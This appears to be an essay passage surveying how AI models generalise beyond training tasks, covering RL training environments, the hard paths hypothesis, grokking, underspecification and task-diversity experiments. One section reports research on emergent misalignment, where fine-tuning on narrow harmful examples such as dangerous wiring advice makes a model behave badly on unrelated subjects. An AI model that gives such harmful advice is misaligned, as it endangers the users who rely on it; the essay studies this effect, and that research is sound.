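Drexler allows that human-like learning may be essential for developing general intelligence, and that open-ended learning can build skills for use in limited tasks. His proposal also still has one hard generalisation problem, because the service that develops new services has to handle requests that nobody foresaw. But this problem is more manageable than the original one, because developing AI systems is a single line of work, every finished service supplies another example of it, and human engineers can help where the automated process fails.

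A more recent argument for coverage comes from Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, who want researchers to stop asking whether models are intelligent and measure how many things they do well. Let $f_M(t)$ be the score of model $M$ on task $t$, between 0 and 1, and let $Q$ be a probability distribution over tasks, as in Baxter's theorem. They define the generality of the model as its average score,

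$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\big[f_M(t)\big]$$

The definition does not depend on how the model got its scores. Dhar and colleagues point out that researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is, and that a good score on tests of it doesn't reliably predict usefulness. In their comparison, the models that did best on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, were not always the ones that did best on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. They also look at how success changes with difficulty, because an average doesn't show whether a model fails only on the hardest tasks or only on trivial ones.

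Dhar and colleagues describe generality as a problem of multitask learning, meaning training on many tasks together. They argue that learning $n$ tasks together shrinks the bound on the generalisation gap by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, so 100 tasks would cut the bound to a tenth. Like Baxter's, this guarantee is for tasks from the same distribution. In their illustration, a robot trained on handball, badminton and polo does well at all three, while a robot trained only on handball and badminton fails at polo. This supports adding polo to the training mixture, but it also leaves open how the first robot would do at a fourth sport.

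An industry has developed to find skills that models lack and sell the means to train them. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and start-ups in this industry. A typical product, called an environment, is a working copy of a website or program with tasks to carry out in it. A task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates, using a copy of the holiday-rental site Airbnb. The first tasks were in mathematics and coding, but demand is now growing for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

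These tasks have to be near the limit of what the model can already do. Training compares many attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted an initial success rate of at least 2% or 3%. Coverage therefore depends on some generalisation, because a model has to succeed at a new task occasionally before RL can make it succeed reliably. Developers can avoid this by first training the model on worked solutions, but someone has to produce them.

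SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, counted more than 35 companies selling environments. It reported that a copied website usually costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. Barber and Denain heard that a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack costs around $300,000, and that a single task mostly costs $200 to $2,000. Scale AI supplies training data to developers including Google DeepMind and Meta. Its head of product for RL environments said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

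Total spending is much less certain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic, apparently the largest buyer, was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and that this was growing rapidly. Both figures could be right, since the first was a plan and the second covers only part of the market. Wing VC also invests in this market, and was among the backers who put $40 million into an environment company in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Even $1 billion would be small compared with the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026.

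$1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) similarly estimates that a large developer could reasonably afford a million environments at $1,000 each. Whether that would cover most of the economy depends on how much training on each task improves performance on others, which is in dispute.

The case for coverage requires only limited generalisation from the tasks a model is trained on. Developers find a valuable skill that their models lack, build training tasks for it, include them in the next training run, and then repeat this for other skills. If they keep this up for a decade, they might automate most jobs with models that still learn far less efficiently than people do. The cycle should also get faster and cheaper as AI systems build more of the training environments. Redwood Research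 expected that effect to be real but gradual, and saw no particular reason to expect a sudden jump once AI systems can build good environments by themselves.

Ngo objected that some jobs, such as that of a chief executive, offer far too little training data. One reply in the spirit of Drexler's proposal is to divide the job into services such as hiring, forecasting and speechwriting. Ngo anticipated this and thought that each task would still depend on the company's whole situation. Drexler also argues that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, so a human chief executive could stay in charge and take advice from many services. This avoids the lack of training data without solving it, and the arrangement might not last if an AI system could do the whole job better than a person with good advice.

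Environment builders offer a more practical reply by making their tasks longer. Barber and Denain found growing interest in tasks that run from start to finish across several programs. These tasks cover more of a working day, but not a chief executive's decisions, which can take years to show results. Ngo conceded that an enormous effort, with help from other task-based systems, might eventually train an AI directly for such a job, but he expected the generalisation-based approach to succeed well before then.

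### Something is missing from the tasks

Ngo suspected in 2020 that most training tasks are the wrong kind. To make this precise, he pictured the loss as a landscape where each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss, so that training moves downhill. He separated the question of how low the generally intelligent models lie compared with all the others from the question of whether downhill steps lead to them or to a local minimum, a dip where every small step leads upwards.

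The easy paths hypothesis is that, in many environments, generally intelligent models do much better than other models and training can readily reach them. The hard paths hypothesis is that few environments lead straightforwardly to general intelligence, even among complicated ones made up of many separate tasks. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the essay for a newsletter, pointed out that the hard paths hypothesis could be true even if a general intelligence would get the best score in most environments, because training would still miss it if the slope towards some narrower solution were steeper. The argument that general abilities lower almost any loss faces the same difficulty.

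Ngo based his argument for hard paths on the history of chess, Go and StarCraft, where training had found the narrow solution each time. He thought the existence of humans, an obvious counterexample, was weak evidence of how common suitable environments are. If the hard paths view is true, developers will need environments with particular features to keep models out of narrow local minima. Candidates at the time included competition among many agents that keep making the task harder for each other, realistic simulations, and certain kinds of human feedback.

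One critic replied that a lack of environments was not holding the field back. Work on Go had not been delayed by the lack of a good simulator, and researchers could still train on many unsolved video games. Ngo agreed that the claim was much weaker for 2020 than for the coming decades. To test it for those later decades, he proposed imagining that researchers suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. If they would not know what to train on to get much closer to AGI, then environments were going to be a bottleneck.

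GPT-3 appeared in the same year and was evidence against Ngo's view. Shah had regarded hard paths as a central reason to expect AGI later than many of his colleagues did. After seeing what GPT-3 could do, he put more weight on the possibility that designing the environment "won't be too hard", and he came to expect AGI sooner than he had before. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. Neither of them gave up the hypothesis entirely. Ngo found it quite plausible that training on language alone would stop improving models before they learned to reason. GPT-3 had succeeded without clearly reasoning, and he took this as the same kind of evidence as the success of the chess programs, though considerably weaker. In a September 2021 summary of his views, he still started from the observation that systems that were far from general had solved several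 of the field's "grand challenges".

Later developments don't fully fit either hypothesis. Developers did add another kind of training to improve reasoning, as Ngo's doubts about language alone would suggest. But the environments that worked were fairly ordinary mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and the models had already been pre-trained on a huge range of text.

### Something is missing from the learning method

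Another reader of Ngo's essay drew the opposite lesson, that GPT-3's training text was fine but its design was at fault. On this view, a better learner would get much more out of the same data, and no choice of tasks can fully make up for a poor learner. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known recent case for this view in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

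Sutskever began with the puzzle of why models that do very well on difficult evaluations may replace one bug with another when asked for a fix, then bring back the first when the user complains. He suggested that how developers choose RL tasks is part of the explanation. Developers pre-trained models on all the text they could find, but for RL they have to decide what to train on, and he thought that they take inspiration from the evaluations on which they want a new model to look good. If models also generalise poorly, their scores will improve much faster than their usefulness. He said only that this could explain a lot, and he based it partly on what he had heard about other companies.

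Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said that current models are like the first student but even more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate variations on them.

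Patel saw two possible responses. Developers could add environments that reward good judgement as well as correct programs, the remedy that coverage suggests. Or they could find a way of learning that makes practice in one environment improve performance in others. Sutskever favours the second, because he thinks models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and that this is a fundamental problem. He wants to build something like a very able 15-year-old, who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. The usual idea of AGI is a finished system that can already do every job, and he said that human beings don't meet that standard either.

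The analogy describes the gap well but doesn't explain it. When Patel asked what the better student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever could only answer that such people have "it". A defender of breadth could say that "it" comes from years of varied experience, which would make the story an argument for broader training. Sutskever said he had opinions about the missing principle but could not discuss them freely, so outsiders can't test them. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reported in January 2026 that his company had nevertheless raised $3 billion. It also said that a large subset of leading researchers believe models like ChatGPT and Claude have hit a dead end, which the top AI companies dispute.

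In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel draws his argument from developers' practice of training models in advance to use web browsers and spreadsheets. He points out that people don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use. If models will soon learn on the job, he argues, the advance training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close.

His best example concerns a biologist whose work included looking at microscope slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook image-classification problem and easy to train for. Patel thought this missed the point, because the task was specific to how her laboratory prepared its slides, and the next week she would have a different one. A job contains a great many such tasks, and building a training set for each would not be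 worthwhile. He sees the same limit in his own work. Models pick clips from a transcript at perhaps a seven-out-of-ten level, but he can't coach them to improve over months as he would an employee.

Patel considered two possible answers to his dilemma. The first was that developers might be using RL to build an automated AI researcher, which would then discover the better learning method. He found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could do this, and noted that developers would not need to teach such a researcher to make a consultant's slides. The second was that teaching a skill once, during training, may be more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but not for the many skills that are specific to one company. This concession is larger than it looks, because even a perfect learner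 would be worth training in advance on anything that millions of users need.

Amodei's later answer about Slack amounts to a third possibility, in which the environments are meant to produce general ability and the particular skills are a side benefit. Patel raised much the same objection with him two months after the essay, so Patel had evidently not changed his mind. But Patel did expect AGI within a decade or two, with human-level learning on the job taking perhaps another 5 to 10 years.

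Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, also belongs here, although people who hold the other views cite him too. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods that use growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. Amodei considers this basically the same as his own hypothesis. Ngo took it to mean that what a model learns will come mainly from its environment, which is why he worried about environments. Sutton is unenthusiastic about language models. Patel summarised his objection as the claim that a system with the core of human learning would not need special environments to learn Excel or PowerPoint, though Patel warned that Sutton might not put it that way.

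Chollet's position also rests on a definition of intelligence. In 2019 he proposed defining it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, after accounting for its built-in knowledge and experience. By that definition, a high score on a task after heavy training on it shows very little, but by Dhar and colleagues' definition it counts in full. They and Chollet could therefore agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether the model was getting closer to general intelligence.

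### Where the views make different predictions

Some of the disagreement is about definitions or about what is worth building, but the views also lead to different expectations on five points.

| Disputed point | Broad training is enough | Cover the tasks | Something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which solutions training finds | Hard and varied tasks push training towards general methods | Any solution will do if it works on the trained tasks | Narrow solutions usually win, because they are easier to reach or because models learn too little from each task |
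| What a wider range of tasks buys | Growing gains on tasks outside the mixture | Gains mostly on the added tasks and their close relatives | Little, unless the tasks have special features or the learning method changes |
| How far RL carries over | From mathematics and code to work that nobody can easily grade | Not far, so each field needs its own environments | Scores rise on evaluations that resemble the environments, and judgement elsewhere lags behind |
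| How systems handle unfamiliar tasks and real work | They pick up most of what a job requires from the prompt | Their ability follows the amount of training in that field | They fail at things that people learn quickly on the job |
| What evolution and human learning show | Heavy training can stand in for much of what evolution gave people | Little, because AI can reach competence by another route | People had unusual origins, or learn by a better method that AI still lacks |

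Tracking how the cost of adding one more skill changes over time would help distinguish breadth from coverage. If breadth produces general ability, each new field should need fewer training tasks than the one before, until a few examples in the prompt are enough. If models can only do what developers have covered, the cost per field should fall only as fast as environments become cheaper to build. Outsiders can't easily measure this, because AI companies disclose little about what their models trained on. Rising scores across many fields wouldn't distinguish the two views, since both predict them. Growth in spending on environments wouldn't either, because a developer might buy a million tasks to teach a million skills or to produce one general ability.

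## Does training favour solutions that reach beyond the scored tasks?

Several solutions can reach the same loss, as the two procedures for adding numbers do, so a model's behaviour on other tasks depends on which solution training finds. Supporters of broad training expect it to find general solutions once the tasks are hard and varied enough. Ngo's hard paths hypothesis implies that training usually finds narrow ones. Much of the direct evidence comes from small models trained between 2020 and 2024, because researchers can work out the possible solutions to a small problem and check which one a network has learned.

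### Equal loss, different behaviour

Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this rate, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 1.2$ with $D = 1$ both give a rate of 0.2 per day, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model of epidemics, the first pair leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 1.5%.

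D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. This is a problem when the models behave differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues use epidemic forecasting as a simple example of this much wider problem.

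To look for the problem in neural networks, the researchers trained the same image-recognition network 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

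The same thing happened with BERT, an early language model. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained five copies with different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. (Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset.) The models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90, so they looked interchangeable. But some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

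Chance differences between training runs explain only part of the failure on the pixelated photographs. The average network lost 56 percentage points, while the spread was only 2.4 points. Training reliably found solutions that did not extend to such pictures, and the random seed affected how badly they failed. A larger network, pre-trained on far more images, averaged 55.5% on the same pictures, so the outcome also depends heavily on the network and its data.

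The transformer that Reizinger and colleagues trained on strings of a's and b's gives a cleaner test, because openings that broke the pattern never occurred in training and so had no effect on the loss. Given such openings, the model still produced equal numbers of a's and b's a little under half the time, whereas untrained networks never did. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive bias. The result gives some support to both sides, since training produced useful behaviour that the loss did not score, but did not produce it reliably.

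Models with equal loss can also differ in how useful they are for learning something else. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from a known grammar, which let them calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. They trained models to fill in a hidden word in each sentence, then froze each model and trained a simple classifier to recover grammatical features of the sentence from the model's internal activity.

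| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with an added goal of spoiling later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of exact word probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of exact probabilities had the lowest possible loss but the worst results on the later tasks, so ordinary training had given the network something useful that the loss did not measure. Larger models also beat smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the dataset, and accuracy on later tasks kept rising after the loss had stopped falling. These results favour general solutions more than the photograph results did. However, the later tasks in the table used sentences from the same source as the pre-training text, and the classifier got training examples of each task.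 The experiment therefore measured how well pre-training prepares a model for related tasks, which is a much easier test than the one Ngo was worried about.

### How a general solution can win

Grokking is the clearest case of a general solution replacing a narrow one. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of a division table, using arithmetic that wraps round at 97. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing showed that 5 comes after 4. The network got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other half of the table until 100,000 steps, but after about a million steps it got nearly all of that half right too.

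*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* worked out what such a network learns, using addition that wraps round at 113. The method resembles a clock with 113 positions. The network turns the hand by $a$ and then by $b$, which leaves it at the position of the sum. It then tests every possible answer $c$ by turning the hand back by $c$ and measuring how close it comes to the start. A single clock would barely separate the right answer from its neighbours, which would score 0.998 against 1. The network therefore combined five clocks that turn at different speeds:

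$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\Big), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

If the clocks all have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2. The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

The clock mechanism had been growing gradually while accuracy on the unseen pairs was still low. The sudden jump came later, as weight decay, a form of regularisation that penalises large weights, removed the memorised answers. More recently, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) developed a theory of how two-layer networks learn these frequencies through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features with a favourable random start come to dominate.

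Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer an explanation of why the memorised answers lose. With weight decay, training lowers

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{pred}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ penalises bad predictions, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every training answer is right, the first term can fall further if the network gives those answers with more confidence, which usually takes larger weights. The second term pushes the weights back down.

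Suppose two parts of the network, called circuits, each compute the answers, one from memory and the other with the clocks. If the clock circuit produces the same confidence with smaller weights, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit. The network still memorises first because memorisation is quicker to learn.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. Memorising another example takes more weight, while the clocks handle it with no extra weight. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the clocks need a sum of squared weights of 100 and memorising adds 0.1 per example. Memorising is more efficient with 500 examples, where it needs a sum of only 50, but not with 5,000, where it needs 500. The two methods are equally efficient at 1,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size.

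They used the theory to predict an effect that nobody had reported, which they called ungrokking. They took a network that had trained on the whole table and generalised perfectly, then trained it further on a small part of the same table. When that part was below the critical size, the network went back to memorising, and its test accuracy fell to almost zero. The drop came at the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicted. Further training made the network lose the general solution, even though that solution still got every example in the smaller training set right.

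They also expected that networks trained near the critical size might end up with a mixture of both methods. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six settled at middling accuracy. Those sizes were somewhat above the estimated critical size, which puts the estimate below about 12% of the 12,769 possible pairs. If that estimate is right, networks that train on 20% of the pairs and have not generalised after 40,000 passes are probably just slow.

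The largest gap in this explanation is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' division experiment. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suggest that ordinary training has some other effect that favours the efficient circuit.

Liu and colleagues describe one possible effect of this kind, a drift towards flat solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Text is never fully predictable, so each batch of examples pushes the weights in a slightly different direction even after the average loss has reached its minimum. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the shape of the loss, these varying pushes gradually move the weights towards flatter solutions with the same loss. In one comparison, the ordinary model was flatter than a model trained to do badly on later tasks, with a curvature of 8.0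 against 19.3, and scored 55.7% on a later task against 50.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for one very simple network, the flattest solution works well beyond the training data. The network sees balanced strings of opening and closing brackets with one bracket hidden, and has to fill it in. It could count the surplus of one kind of bracket, or it could fit the answers using many random features. Counting is the flattest solution. The new task is to give the surplus in random strings, most of which are unbalanced and never occurred in training. After the last layer has trained on $n$ examples of the new task, the flattest model does it perfectly with probability at least $1 - 2^{-n}$, or more than 99.9% for ten examples. Liu and colleagues chose the problem to make a proof possible, and both tasks depend on the same count. But the proof shows how a bias that is absent from the loss function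 can select a solution that works beyond the training task.

### Does preventing overfitting produce broad generalisation?

Ngo wondered how "preventing overfitting" relates to the broad generalisation that lets people do mathematics, which they did not evolve to do. The grokking experiments suggest that preventing overfitting helps with a much narrower kind of generalisation. Their test examples come from the same table as the training examples, so they measure train-to-test generalisation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking as a transition from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". That description is fair within the table, but the principle the network learned does not extend to other tables. A network whose clocks have 113 positions would give wrong answers if the arithmetic wrapped round at 97 instead.

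Weight decay works against memorising because a model needs larger weights to memorise more examples. In the addition example, however, neither the two-digit procedure nor general carrying needs larger weights when the developer adds more two-digit sums. Weight decay will favour whichever needs smaller weights in that network, which could easily be the two-digit procedure. So regularisation can discourage a model from relying on individual examples without discouraging it from relying on features that all the training examples share.

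A simple rule can also be hard for a network to find. Power and colleagues trained networks to predict the remainder when $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ is divided by 97. A person can write this rule in one line, but the networks never generalised within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when they trained on 95% of the table. On another table, weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes they tried. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that anyone who explains success by a preference for small weights must also explain why small weights are a good sign in that particular network design. The same function may need small weights in one design and large weights in another.

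The efficiency argument might extend to new tasks if the training mixture contains enough tasks. Suppose one general method can handle a thousand training tasks. A model that learns each task separately needs a thousand procedures, so past some number of tasks the general method would be more efficient. This would give supporters of broad training a mechanism for the generalisation they expect, but it goes well beyond the experiments of Varma and colleagues, which varied the number of examples and not the number of tasks. They also warn that their tables had two distinct kinds of solution, whereas a language model combines many circuits for skills such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which probably differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they form.

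The argument may apply to in-context learning. Varma and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which a network first learned to pick up patterns from its prompt. Without weight decay, the network later replaced this ability with knowledge stored in its weights, but with weight decay the ability stayed strong. Varma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that circuit efficiency explains the difference, because a general method for using the prompt does not need to store each pattern separately. If they are right, weight decay can help preserve an ability that is useful on new tasks, provided that the training data rewards that ability.

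Recent work on language models also describes a preference for simplicity that makes generalisation worse. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), a model can often predict the same text in several ways, such as by recognising a familiar phrase, a common sentence pattern or the topic, or by following the reasoning. The loss drops once the model learns the easiest of these, even if it has not learned to follow the reasoning. Suppose a physics solution ends with "so the ball lands after 2 seconds". A model that has seen many similar exercises can guess the 2 because such answers are usually small whole numbers, so learning to do the calculation lowers the loss by less than it otherwise would.

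The remedy proposed there is to change the data. Developers train a small trial model for a short time, perhaps a third of one pass through the data, and record which examples it learns early. In the main training run, they then repeat or rephrase the harder examples to give more weight to features that the easy examples do not teach. This can only strengthen features that some training example already contains, so developers still need relevant training data.

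A preference for simple solutions therefore helps when the alternative is memorising thousands of separate answers, but hurts when a shallow cue is simpler than the skill developers want. Regularisation can't distinguish a shallow cue from a real skill if both fit all the training data.

### Wide generalisation that nobody wanted

Training on a narrow task sometimes changes behaviour far outside it. Betley and colleagues drew attention to one such effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. As Turner, Soligo and colleagues describe it in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it broadly misaligned, so that it behaves badly on subjects the examples did not cover. Experts surveyed before the discovery was published found this result highly unexpected.

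A small change to the model is enough to produce the effect. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced a simplified version of the effect in a language model with about 14 billion parameters by adding adapters (small sets of extra weights) to only nine of its layers. Each adapter was the smallest possible kind, which can change its layer's output in only one direction.

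This is another case in which two solutions fit the same training data. A model fine-tuned on dangerous advice about electrical wiring could learn to give dangerous advice only about wiring, or in general. The fine-tuning loss cannot distinguish between these solutions, because every example is about wiring. Emergent misalignment is the second solution, so training does not always find the narrowest one.

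Circuit efficiency is one possible reason. The narrow solution has to give dangerous advice and also check that the subject is wiring, while the broad one needs no check. Researchers can test this by training one model to behave badly only on the chosen subject and letting another become broadly misaligned. They can then compare the loss each solution reaches with weight changes of the same size, and its flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when they add a little random noise to the weights. If the broad solution reaches a lower loss and is also flatter, efficiency and flatness would both help to explain why training finds it. If the narrow solution does as well on both, training more likely finds the broad one because it is easier to reach.

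Emergent misalignment is good evidence that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour broadly, but much weaker evidence that it can create general ability. The model had already learned from its pre-training text what harmful behaviour looks like across many subjects, and fine-tuning may only have made it more likely to behave that way. A network trained only on chess, starting from random weights, has no such knowledge.

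The result also shows the difference between how far a behaviour spreads and whether anyone wants it to. A company might fine-tune a model to write very short emails to customers and find that it also gives very short answers to medical questions, which may leave out something important. The developers wanted short text only in the emails. Developers who hope for broad generalisation therefore need to test which behaviours have generalised, as well as how widely.

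### An experiment that would settle the point

Researchers could test the preference directly by starting two models from different solutions with the same loss and checking how further training changes their solutions. Reizinger and colleagues have shown how to build such models for small grammars by adding helpful or misleading examples. The ungrokking experiment shows how to test whether a model keeps its solution as training continues.

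The full experiment would train a large language model from scratch on a known mixture of tasks. Before training, the researchers would remove every example of one family of tasks and any text that explains how to do them. After training, they would give one copy of the model extra training until it could do the removed tasks by a method that also works on the remaining tasks. They would train another copy to fail the removed tasks while doing equally well on everything else. Once the two copies had the same loss on the filtered mixture, the extra training would stop, and both would continue training on that mixture alone.

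If both copies ended up able to do the removed tasks, that would mean training favours the general solution, at least for that family. If both ended up failing, it would mean training favours the narrow one. If each copy stayed as it started, the result would depend mainly on which solution training reaches first. That possibility is important because of Ngo's hard paths hypothesis, and the researchers could investigate it by training more copies from different random starting weights.

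Models can also forget a skill because they no longer practise it. The experiment would therefore need a comparison skill unrelated to anything in the training mixture, to show how fast models forget when the general solution has no advantage. It would also need several families of removed tasks, from close relatives of the training tasks to very different ones, because evidence that training favours a general method of carrying over one that works only for two-digit addition would tell us little about tasks as different as running a company.

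Researchers would probably learn most by varying the number of different tasks in the mixture. In the modular addition experiments, training favoured the general solution only above a critical number of examples. If models also begin to do well on removed tasks above some number of training tasks, researchers could measure how that number grows as the removed tasks become less like the rest. Slow growth would support using broad training to prepare models for tasks they weren't trained on. If the number grew so fast that developers had to include nearly every kind of task anyway, broad training would have little advantage over training on each kind of task directly.

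## Does a wider range of training tasks extend a model's reach?

In at least one simple setting, a model can handle new tasks once it has trained on enough different ones. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on in-context linear regression and varied the number of different regression problems in the training data. Statistical theory gives the best possible solutions exactly, so they could check which solution each model had learned.

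### A threshold in the number of tasks

Each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients. A prompt contains 16 examples of one task. Each example has eight random input numbers and an output, which is the sum of each input times its coefficient, plus some noise. A task could be pricing houses in one town, with the coefficients as the local prices of a square metre of floor, a garage and so on. The model has to predict each output by working out the coefficients from the earlier examples.

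The researchers drew $M$ tasks at random from a bell-shaped distribution, trained the model on those tasks only, and tested it on fresh draws from the same distribution. One way to do well in training is to assume that every prompt comes from one of the $M$ training tasks. This method, which we can call task averaging, gives each training task a share $p_i$ according to how well its coefficients $w_i$ fit the examples so far, and then averages the coefficients:

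$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the input and output of example $j$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The alternative is ridge regression, which ignores the training tasks and fits new coefficients to the examples, with a slight pull towards zero:

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

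where $X$ and $y$ collect all the inputs and outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose each task has a single coefficient, which was 1 or 3 in the training tasks and is 2.5 in a new task. The prompt contains two noise-free examples, in which inputs of 1 and 2 give outputs of 2.5 and 5, so the correct output for an input of 4 is 10. With $\sigma^2$ = 0.25, as in the experiment, task averaging puts almost all the weight on 3, the closest training coefficient, and predicts 12. Ridge regression estimates the coefficient as 2.38 and predicts 9.5.

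With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like task averaging, so it was excellent on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it began to beat task averaging on new tasks. More examples of each task moved the model towards task averaging until the number of tasks passed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, after which they moved it towards ridge regression. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not change that threshold.

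Task averaging has the lowest possible training loss for any finite number of training tasks, because the loss is computed only on those tasks. A transformer above the threshold does well on new tasks only because training doesn't reach that minimum. Weight decay lowered the threshold, as circuit efficiency would suggest, but it also made the models less accurate.

The experiment also separates two ways variety might help. Task averaging gets better at new tasks as $M$ grows only through coverage, because some training task is then likely to be close to each new one. A model that does better than task averaging on new tasks has some reach beyond its training tasks. The threshold was roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks for problems with 8, 16 and 32 coefficients, so it about doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled. The number of tasks needed to cover the space would grow exponentially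 with the number of coefficients. With about a million training tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in all three cases, while task averaging fell further behind as the number of coefficients grew.

This is generalisation to new tasks, but only to tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, which is the condition Baxter's theorem requires.

### Tasks from outside the training distribution

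In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left part of the space of tasks out of training. They gave each task ten coefficients and made all tasks the same overall size, so each task is a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. They trained models only on tasks within a certain angle of the north pole and tested them on tasks all the way to the south pole.

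When the training area reached less than about 120° from the north pole, the models did well inside it and badly outside. Beyond about 120°, they did equally well everywhere, even at the south pole, which was still 60° from the nearest training task. This is less impressive given that an area reaching 120° from the pole covers about 94% of a ten-dimensional sphere, most of whose surface lies near the equator. The threshold was about the same in three dimensions, where such an area covers 75%. The models had partial success with much smaller areas, reaching 45° from the pole, which cover less than 1% of the ten-dimensional sphere.

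Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks memorised them and failed on all new ones. With plenty of tasks from a small area, models handled new tasks only in that area. They handled the whole sphere only when the training tasks were numerous enough and covered a large enough area. When the prompt contained only a few examples, however, models specialised in a small area beat least squares, the standard way of fitting coefficients, because training had already narrowed down which tasks were likely.

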